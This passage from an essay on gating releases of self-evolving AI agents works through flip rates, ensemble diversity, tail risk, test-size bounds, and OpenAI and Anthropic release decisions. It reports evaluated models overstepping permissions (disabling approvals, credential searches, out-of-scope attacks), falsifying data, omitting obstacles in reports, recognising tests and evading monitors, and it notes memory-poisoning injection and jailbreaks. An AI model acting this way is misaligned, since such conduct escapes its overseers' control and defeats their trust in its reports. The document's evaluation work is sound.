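Strongly preferring top performers as parents left the best solution about as good as before, but cut the share of possible behaviours that the archive covered from almost all to about half. This supports some restraint in favouring top performers, but not a novelty bonus, because choosing parents at random already worked as well as anything else the researchers tried.

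Calamita and colleagues also found that offspring of parents with short family histories were more likely to enter an archive, but offspring of parents with long ones were more likely to remain there 1,000 generations later. A team that judges its novelty rule by the number of candidates admitted may therefore be rewarding agents that soon drop out. However, favouring parents with either long or short histories did no better than choosing parents at random.

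The stepping-stone argument supports storing an unusual agent, which takes few resources, and occasionally building on it, because its descendants may be better. That is no reason to release the agent to users, who would get its mistakes now and might never use a better descendant. All three systems drop novelty as a criterion when they choose a finished product. Weng and colleagues run the full benchmark on the two best-performing agents, *Frontis-MA1* submits the program with the best validation result, and *Hyperagents* runs the final test only on its highest-scoring agents.

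In the running example, the formula from *Group-Evolving Agents* would give candidate C a score of 0.70, B 0.37 and A 0.27. C is the clear choice of parent under that formula, but deploying it would break 90 working tasks.

### Disagreement with the incumbent

The 90 tasks that C would break are negative flips. A positive flip is the reverse, a task that the candidate gets right and the incumbent gets wrong. Both rates are shares of all tasks, so:

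change in success rate = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

A gain of 3 points could come from 3% positive flips (tasks only the new model gets right) and no negative flips (tasks only the old model gets right), or from 9% positive and 6% negative flips. In the second case, the new model fails tasks that people may have stopped checking long ago and that other software may depend on.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) report a case much like the second in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They updated an image classifier to recognise more kinds of object, then tested it on the kinds it already knew. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but the negative flip rate was 6.14%. The new model must therefore have corrected the old model's errors on about 9.4% of the images and introduced new errors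 on 6.1%. Negative flips can be just as common when overall accuracy barely changes. One of their specially trained models had an error rate of 25.46%, almost exactly the old model's, and a negative flip rate of 6.02%.

That special training helps. Without it, a model of the same design had a negative flip rate of 9.15%. During training, the method adds a bonus to the model's scores for the new kinds of object but not the old ones, so the model has to learn clearer boundaries around the old kinds. It also trains the model to imitate correct answers from both the old model and a separately trained new one. A team that can retrain a candidate with too many flips could therefore do that instead of rejecting it.

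Teams should check which denominator a published flip rate uses, because some researchers divide by the tasks the incumbent got right instead of by all tasks. Candidate A breaks 40 of the 800 tasks the incumbent solves, which is 4% of all tasks but 5% of the solved ones. The gap is much larger when the incumbent is weak. If the incumbent solves 20% of tasks and the candidate breaks a quarter of those, the flip rate is 5% of all tasks or 25% of solved tasks. A 5% limit would pass the candidate on the first measure and reject it on the second.

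A flip rate also falls automatically as a candidate improves, because a model that makes few mistakes has few chances to break anything. To allow for this, a team can compare the rate with what it would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated:

expected rate = incumbent's success rate × candidate's failure rate

For the ImageNet update this is 74.45% × 22.32% = 16.6%, so the actual rate was 37% of the expected one. The running example gives a more surprising result:

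| | Expected rate | Actual rate | Tasks that both it and the incumbent fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 11.2% | 4% | 100 of 1,000 |
| Candidate B | 14.4% | 3% | 150 of 1,000 |
| Candidate C | 8.0% | 9% | 10 of 1,000 |

A and B mostly keep the incumbent's strengths and weaknesses. C fails slightly more of the tasks the incumbent solves than an unrelated agent with the same success rate would, so it would effectively be a different product for users.

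Some flips happen by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, two runs of that agent will show a negative flip rate of about 16% (0.8 × 0.2). A team should therefore run the incumbent twice and use the flip rate between those runs as the baseline.

### Can a service predict which answers will flip?

If a service could recognise the requests that a new model will get wrong, it could send them to the old model and avoid most of the harm. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict these errors. They studied six updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, on multiple-choice, mathematics and coding questions. They made each model always choose its most probable next token so that answers would not change by chance. The updates raised average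 accuracy by 4 to 29 points, but the new models still got some questions wrong that the old models had answered correctly.

The theory that negative flips are simply hard questions the old model got right by luck works for multiple choice but mostly fails for code. Sheng and Lu tested it by checking whether the old model had been less confident on the questions that flipped. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the five updates between models of similar ability, low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but only between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, a coding test.

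They then tried other signals, asking of each whether it improved on the new model's own confidence. Some of these compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much less probable the old model finds the new model's answer. No signal was best everywhere:

- On multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, the new model's confidence was usually enough.
- On harder mathematics, comparing the versions helped for three of the five updates.
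- On code, comparing the versions helped most often, but the size and even the direction of the effect changed from one update to the next.

Combining several comparison signals rarely beat using the best one alone. The coding results are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval.

Another problem is that a live service does not know which questions the old model would get right. When Sheng and Lu stopped giving the predictor this information, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both models fail, where going back to the old model does not help.

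The researchers simulated three cases of a service that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems out of 164, and the researchers had picked the signal for that case after seeing the results. The models were small and did not use extended reasoning, so a better signal may exist for larger agents. Several of these signals also need a model's internal values, which companies that sell models through an API do not usually provide.

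For now, a gate has to find negative flips directly, by running both versions on the same tasks with known answers.

### Disagreement with the pool

Some services combine several agents' answers by voting or averaging. A new agent then helps mainly by making different mistakes from the others. **Error correlation**, *r*, measures how closely two agents' errors match. It is 1 if they always err together, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

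Suppose *n* agents have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is:

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With unrelated errors it would be only σ²/*n*. The **effective number of models** is the number of unrelated models that would give the same variance:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For a reported group of seven models with *r* = 0.285, this gives 7/2.71 = 2.58, so the seven models were equivalent to fewer than three with unrelated errors. Adding an eighth with the same correlation raises the figure only to 2.67, and adding more such models can never raise it above 1/*r*, or about 3.5. An eighth model whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise it to 3.20.

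Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found something close to this in forecasting. They took 113 yes-or-no questions about world events and five models, one of them fine-tuned for forecasting. A team consisted of five forecasts, with at most three from one model, and the researchers scored all 101 possible teams. The best team used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then banned each model in turn and found the best team without it:

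| Model banned | Loss, on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 points |
| Fine-tuned model | about 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 points |

Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy but was the hardest model to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. A promotion gate based only on individual accuracy would have undervalued Grok 4.

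The losses are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, which biases the result in its favour. They work for Mantic, a company with its own forecasting system, though it is hard to see how that would favour Grok 4. They trust the ranking more than the exact numbers, which seems right, although 113 questions is not many even for a ranking.

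There is a mathematical reason to expect diversity to help, and the same mathematics shows its limits. For an average of forecasts, this identity is exact:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around their average

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The spread is 0.04, so the combined forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. The identity guarantees that this is no higher than the models' average error, but the combined forecast can still be worse than the better model alone. Here its squared error is nine times as large.

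Voting has the same weakness. In one reported case, a plurality vote among seven models, where the most common answer wins, was right 88.6% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.3% of the time. This can happen even when the models' errors are unrelated. If a model that is right 95% of the time votes with two that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, because the two weaker models outvote the strong one slightly more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

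Diversity therefore helps a vote or an average most when the members are about equally good, as in the forecasting study, where the models' individual scores were within a few points of each other. It helps much less when one model is far ahead, and it doesn't correct mistakes that all the members share.

If the service can reliably check answers, it can use whichever agent succeeds and no longer needs a majority. In the running example, the incumbent and candidate C both fail on only 10 of the 1,000 tasks, so together they could solve up to 99%, compared with up to 85% for the incumbent and B. The 90 tasks that C breaks count heavily against it as a replacement but do little harm if the incumbent stays in service too. The company would have to pay for both agents on some tasks, and C's unsafe outcomes would still be a problem.

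### Disagreement among judges

For work with no single correct answer, such as a report or a reply to a customer, a team may ask several people or language models to grade each result. Disagreement among these judges affects how far the score can be trusted, but it doesn't make the candidate better or worse. A gate that stores only the average loses this information. For example, grades of 7, 7 and 7 have the same average as 4, 7 and 10, but the second set gives much less reason to believe that the answer deserves a 7.

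How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. If one judge grades the same answer differently each time, averaging more grades will reduce the noise. If one judge consistently rewards detail and another rewards brevity, more grades will not help, and the team has to decide which it wants. Judges can also disagree because the right answer is itself open to dispute. *Hyperagents* treats peer review as having no objective truth, so it scores its reviewing agents on how well they predict the conferences' actual decisions.

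Judges can share errors like other models, so the effective number applies to them too. Suppose seven judges grade an answer on a ten-point scale and their grades have a standard deviation of 1.5. If their errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the average is 1.5/√7 = 0.57 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.285, the effective number of judges is 2.58 and the standard error is 1.5/√2.58 = 0.93 points. A team that treats the seven as independent will mistake noise for real differences.

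Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right, because judges who approve almost everything will usually agree. Two judges who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. In one run described in *Hyperagents*, a reviewing agent accepted 99% of papers and was right on 49%, about as often as a coin toss. A panel of such agents would almost always agree, but its verdicts would be useless. Including some answers of known quality helps check whether the judges can tell good from bad. How reliable language models are as judges is a separate question, which requires comparing them with human graders.

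### Which kind of disagreement counts for a candidate

A gate with a single field called "disagreement" would mix a reason to reject a candidate, a reason to keep it and a reason to test it again. The three need separate fields, and their effect depends on the promotion:

| | Admission to the archive | Choice as a parent | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the incumbent** (negative flips) | Little weight, because no user depends on the candidate | Little weight, unless its descendants are likely to inherit the losses | Against |
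| **With the pool** (different errors) | For, especially if it solves tasks that the others fail | For, if it also performs reasonably well | For, if it will work alongside other agents; no weight if it will work alone |
| **Among judges** (uncertain score) | Neither; admit it and record the uncertainty | Neither; test again if the score decides the choice | Neither; hold for review if the uncertainty could change the decision |

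## Scoring risk and setting limits on it

In the running example, risk is the number of unsafe outcomes in 1,000 adversarial tests. Candidate B has 3 and the incumbent has 4, a difference that could easily be luck. A rude reply also counts as much as a deleted database, and the score doesn't measure what a criminal could do with each model.

### What a risk score can hold

The word "risk" covers at least four things in a promotion decision:

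- *Frequency* is how often the candidate does something unsafe.
- *Severity* is how bad its worst outcomes are.
- *Misuse potential* is what someone with bad intentions could do with its help.
- *Authority* is the set of permissions it holds, such as which files it can change and which actions need a person's approval.

A release can reduce one kind of risk and increase another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions. Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. But Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is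 therefore less likely to do damage on an ordinary task, but would be more useful to a criminal who got past its safeguards. If a gate combined these two risks into one score, the score could improve or worsen depending on how they were weighted.

Frequency also depends on the harness. When the instructions included OpenAI's confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need a user's approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%, narrowing the gap between the models by two-thirds. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap is the relevant one for live use.

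Authority is the easiest of the four to miss, because a candidate can gain permissions without failing any test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that update their own memory, tools or workflows, and argues that evidence that an update is useful does not by itself authorize its wider use. It also describes how harmless information can become dangerous as an agent reuses it. For example, an agent may save a line from a web page to memory, later treat that note as an instruction, and then follow it when using a tool.

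In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the fixes under certain conditions. Astra enabled every available action across the helper's chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The helper had not yet harmed anyone, so a count of harmful outcomes would have missed the problem. A gate can catch such changes by comparing the candidate's permissions with the incumbent's and sending any new permission to a person for review.

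### Why an average hides severity

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 tasks. Agent X makes 20 mistakes that cost $50 each, and Agent Y makes one that costs $1,000. The **expected loss** multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results:

expected loss = Σ probability × loss

For X this is 0.02 × $50 = $1 per task, and for Y it is 0.001 × $1,000 = $1. A company that can absorb twenty $50 losses but not one $1,000 loss needs a different measure. **Tail loss**, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) in finance, is the average loss over only the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of tasks at the 99% level.

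| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a loss | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per task | $1 | $1 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks | $20 | $20 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% | $50 | $100 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% | $50 | $1,000 |

Agent Y causes losses far less often than X and has the same expected loss, but X is safer once the tail is narrow enough. The worst 5% of tests is too wide to distinguish them because it includes every loss that either agent caused. The team should therefore choose a tail no wider than the frequency of the events it fears. However, a narrow tail contains very little data, since the worst 0.1% of 1,000 tests is one test.

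Many harms have no obvious dollar value, so developers often grade them on a scale. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with Astra and Sol, and an automated monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

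| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Level 3 cases would barely affect an average of these grades. Astra's 34 serious cases would contribute 102 points, while more than 7,000 minor ones would contribute at least one point each. If the number of serious cases doubled, about 100 fewer minor ones would be enough to cancel the increase. OpenAI avoids this by reporting the levels separately. Even separate totals can hide a change in the kind of misbehaviour. For example, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

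### Rare failures need many tests

Neither model reached level 4 in 54,218 tasks, but that does not mean the true rate is zero. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent test, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the 54,218 tasks, the bound is about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could therefore reach level 4 about 55 times a day without contradicting the test. The bound also assumes that the monitor catches every case and that future tasks resemble the tested ones.

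A team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

Small tests can easily miss a rare failure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. According to the system card, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

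When some tests do fail, the bound is higher than 3/*n*. Suppose the team in the running example sets a limit of 0.5% on unsafe outcomes in adversarial tests:

| | Unsafe outcomes in 1,000 tests | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Does it meet the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Not shown |
| Candidate A | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% | Not shown |
| Candidate B | 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% | Not shown |
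| Candidate C | 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% | No |

Candidate B's estimated failure rate is within the limit, but a model with a true rate of nearly 0.8% would produce three or fewer failures 5% of the time. If B keeps failing at the same rate, about 4,000 tests would be enough to show that it meets the limit, because 12 failures in 4,000 give an upper bound of 0.49%. But if B's true rate is 0.3%, it has a little under a 60% chance of passing a test of that size. About 9,000 tests would raise the chance to roughly 90%.

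Tests have not shown that the incumbent meets the limit either. At its estimated rate of 0.4%, showing this would take about 14,000 tests, because that rate is closer to the limit than B's and the bound must therefore be tighter. A team that rejects B for lack of proof and keeps the incumbent has not shown that its service is safer as a result. It should test both models further, or test only whether B is worse than the incumbent.

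These calculations treat the tests as independent. A thousand tests made by rewording 50 attacks provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks, because a model that resists one version will probably resist the others.

Real attackers can also try again. OpenAI reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% with Sol to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 19% chance of getting through to Astra at least once in 100 tries, compared with 98% for Sol. OpenAI therefore runs a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

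The attackers in a test need to be as skilled as real attackers. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system.

### Models that recognise a test

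All these bounds assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in service. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, which makes the risk score too low. Suppose candidate B recognised half of its 1,000 adversarial tests and behaved perfectly in those. Its three failures would then come from only 500 informative tests, so the estimated rate would be 0.6%, with an upper bound of about 1.6%.

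This problem occurs in current models. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high reasoning effort and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also raise its risk score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out simulated attacks outside its assigned targets and often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacked only because it knew that nobody would suffer, the test overstates the danger. But other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, so that explanation is not very reassuring.

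Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did by replaying coding tasks. A second model then tried to tell each replayed run from the original, and mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they were aware of being tested. These appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. On tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer level 3 cases than Sol, so voiced awareness does not explain its better result.

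Astra may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Its written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, and it has more control over what it writes there. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, recommends using a conservative upper bound on what a model can do if it deliberately underperforms in tests of dangerous capabilities and testers can't overcome the problem.

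### A limit or a price

Suppose the team has measured risk as well as it can. Should a large enough gain in usefulness make up for more of it?

Supporters of a hard limit argue that a model's benefits shouldn't offset its risks, because the benefits and harms usually go to different people. The company earns the revenue, while a stranger whose hospital loses its records gets nothing in return. The estimates are also weakest where the harm is greatest. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe well enough to multiply it by the harm, while revenue from a launch is easy to forecast, so the forecast tends to get more weight. The people doing the calculation usually want to launch as well. Small increases in risk also compound. If ten successive promotions each accept 20% more risk for a good reason, the final model has about six times the original risk. A limit fixed in advance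 guards against all of these problems, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers specify risk thresholds beforehand and be prepared to pause if the promised safeguards are missing.

Supporters of scoring risk as a penalty reply that no useful model has zero risk, and that refusing to promote one also harms people. If the incumbent is riskier than the candidate, a limit that blocks the candidate makes people less safe. Limits also treat similar cases very differently. Under a 0.5% limit, a rate of 0.51% fails and 0.49% passes, but a candidate that passes gains nothing by lowering its rate to 0.01%. A penalty rewards every reduction and forces the company to state how bad it thinks a failure is.

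Suppose 1% of live requests are adversarial and candidate C fails on them as often as it did in testing. Over a million tasks, C would cause 200 unsafe outcomes and the incumbent 40. C would also solve 100,000 more tasks, worth $50,000 at 50 cents each, for an extra running cost of $20,000. The net gain is $30,000, or $187.50 for each of the 160 extra unsafe outcomes. Promoting C is worthwhile if a typical unsafe outcome costs less than $187.50. That might be true of rude replies, but surely not of leaks of customers' bank details.

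Those who favour weighing risk against usefulness also argue that any limit above zero already makes this trade-off, even if nobody admits it. A team that allows five unsafe outcomes per 1,000 tests has accepted them in exchange for some amount of useful work. Setting the limit at zero doesn't avoid the trade-off, because no finite number of tests can show that a candidate meets that limit.

In the running example, we can calculate what penalty per unsafe outcome is equivalent to a limit. If a team goes by the counts alone and picks the model that solves the most tasks with no more than five unsafe outcomes, it picks A. Another team sets no limit but subtracts a fixed penalty from the number of tasks solved for each unsafe outcome. It also picks A if the penalty is between 2.5 and 40 tasks, but picks C if the penalty is smaller and B if it is larger. *Marginal utility as a resource-allocation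 rule for sovereign document AI* (Gans Combe, 2026) proves a similar result for dividing a fixed memory budget inside a language model. When every item uses the same amount of memory and there are no ties at the cutoff, the budget selects the same items as any penalty on memory use within a certain range.

The result does not hold for every promotion decision. Suppose a candidate D solves 990 tasks with six unsafe outcomes. The limit rejects D, so the first team still picks A. The second team would prefer A to D only if its penalty exceeded 65 tasks per unsafe outcome, but with any penalty above 40 it prefers B to A, so no single penalty would make it pick A. The argument is right that each refusal implies a minimum penalty for harm, since rejecting D gives up 130 solved tasks to avoid two unsafe outcomes. But it does not follow that a limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty.

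Rejecting D over one unsafe outcome would be easy to defend if such an outcome could kill someone, but hard to defend if it were minor. This suggests using hard limits for severe or irreversible harm and a penalty in the score for other harm. A team still has to weigh benefits when it sets a limit, but it can do so before it has a candidate that it badly wants to release.

### How OpenAI decided on three versions of Astra

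OpenAI's framework reserves its strictest rules for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. For Critical models, the 2025 version calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

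These thresholds set conditions that become stricter as capability rises, but they do not cap how capable a released model may be. The company itself judges whether it has met the conditions. An outsider can't check that decision as they could check a 0.5% limit, because "sufficiently" has no number attached.

GPT-6 Astra tested the Critical rule in practice. *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release by citing stronger safeguards, including better resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of all external use that involves tools. It also admits that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

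*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. For users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high risk, the model can refuse a wider range of requests. This is promotion by level of access, which sets who may use which functions instead of applying one decision to everyone. It works well for limiting misuse, because the same capability is more dangerous with some users than with others. It does less to limit the risk that a model will exceed its instructions while working for a trusted user.

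AISI's results on that second danger conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI ran simulated cyber tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In those tests, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The wording of the task also matters a great deal. In OpenAI's published results, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

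OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that she also said safety and alignment involve a trade-off. Here the trade-off was with persistence. The new model gave up less readily on difficult tasks but sometimes carried on without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

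So OpenAI described a trade-off but acted as if it had a limit. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. That would fit a rule against regressing on any safety measure, but the next release makes such a rule unlikely.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitoring. OpenAI had therefore accepted some deterioration in honest reporting, one of the two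 areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, though the deterioration may well have been smaller this time. Because OpenAI published no limit, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard had changed.

### Anthropic's limits and its competitors

Anthropic's written case for its models relies more openly on probabilities. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. This is closer to scoring risk than to setting a fixed limit, because it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Anthropic also keeps capability thresholds, and the report lists updates to two of them, for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold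 as it learns more, but when it can revise its own limits, their strength depends on the procedure for changing them.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

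A serious argument for this is that if a careful company stops and a less careful one a few weeks behind does not, the world gets the dangerous model almost as soon, with weaker safeguards. On this view, what matters is how much risk the company adds to what would exist without it. The objection is that every company can reason the same way, and if each will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause when they are close together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so it may be rare for any of them to be well ahead.

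The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new version for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Amodei's answer, which lists costly decisions Anthropic took anyway, including delaying a model called Mythos.

Anthropic has since given him another example. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January to meet higher safety and security standards. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), he said that no incident had prompted the decision and called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, given how close the competition is. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports from the same essay that the company has also paused the general release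 of new advanced models. Anthropic has therefore shown that it will slow down without being obliged to. This is good evidence about its present leaders, but a binding limit is meant for times when a company's leaders would rather go ahead.

Withholding a model from customers also leaves some risk. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes debates at both companies about keeping future models inside their own laboratories and notes Anthropic's warning that this does not eliminate the danger. An unreleased model may still have access to internal code and help build its successor. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely as coding agents.

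## Rules for turning six scores into one decision

Most of the common rules for combining scores select candidate B, but others can select A or C, and one selects no candidate. The rules differ mainly in whether a gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another.

| Rule | How it chooses | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Promotes a candidate only if it is at least as good as the incumbent on every dimension and better on one | Nobody on all six dimensions; B on utility, cost, latency and risk alone |
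| Weighted sum | Takes the highest total of weighted scores | B |
| Limits, then one objective | Removes models that break a limit, then takes the one that solves the most tasks | B, or B held for more tests |
| Lexicographic order | Compares models on the most important dimension and uses the next only to break ties | A, B or C, depending on the order and on what counts as a tie |
| Ratio | Takes the most solved tasks per dollar, with a reduction for slow answers | B |
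| Worst-dimension rule | Takes the model whose lowest score is highest | B |

### Pareto dominance

B solves more tasks than the incumbent, costs 4 cents less per task, is a second faster at p95, had one fewer unsafe outcome and scores higher on novelty. It fails to dominate the incumbent only because of disagreement, since the incumbent's negative flip rate is zero by definition and B's is not. Even a free, instant and perfectly safe model that solved 999 of the 1,000 tasks would not dominate the incumbent if the incumbent had solved the remaining one.

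The incumbent's disagreement score of zero is partly an artefact, because two runs of the same agent also produce flips. If the incumbent lost at least 3% of all tasks in a second run, and the team used that figure as the incumbent's disagreement score, B would dominate the incumbent on all six dimensions.

No model dominates another in the remaining pairs either. A solves more tasks than B but costs three times as much, and C solves the most but has the most flips and unsafe outcomes. All four models are therefore on the **Pareto front**, the set of models that no other model dominates.

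This result was likely whatever the models were like. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, consider two options with independent random scores on *m* dimensions and no ties. Each option has an even chance of being better on any one dimension, so:

chance that one dominates the other = 2 × (1/2)ᵐ

If scores are random, the chance that one of two candidates beats the other on every score is 50% with two scores, 12.5% with four and about 3% (2/64) with six. Two candidates with six random scores are therefore incomparable about 97% of the time. Four models form six pairs, so random scores would leave all four on the Pareto front at least 81% of the time. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, on a family of artificial test problems, fewer than 5% of all solutions were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven, and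 more than 99% with twenty.

Real scores are correlated. Cost and latency often rise together because both depend on how many tokens a model writes, and this makes dominance more common. But utility often improves only at a higher cost, which makes dominance rarer.

Pareto dominance is useful because it needs no weights. People who disagree about how much a second of waiting is worth can still agree to reject a model that is slower, more expensive, less safe and less useful than another. The method is better for discarding candidates than for choosing among those that remain, and it works best with only the dimensions that matter for the promotion. For live use, this means leaving out novelty and setting a limit on disagreement.

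Under dominance, a difference of one unsafe outcome also counts as real, even when it could be luck. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing cautious estimates. They subtract one standard deviation from each option's estimated quality, add one to its estimated cost, and recommend the options that no other option dominates on those figures. On one benchmark, this produced no false recommendations even after a tenth of the full testing. But an option with few tests looks worse than it probably is, which favours an incumbent with a long record.

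An archive can use dominance as its entry rule. *SpecForge* (2026), a self-improvement method for coding agents, records a separate pass rate for each part of a program. A new version enters the archive if no stored version dominates it, and it replaces any stored versions it dominates. To choose parents, the method gives a version one credit for each part on which it has the best pass rate. Applied to the six dimensions here, that scheme would give B three credits, C two and the incumbent one. A is on the front but would get none, because it isn't best on any dimension.

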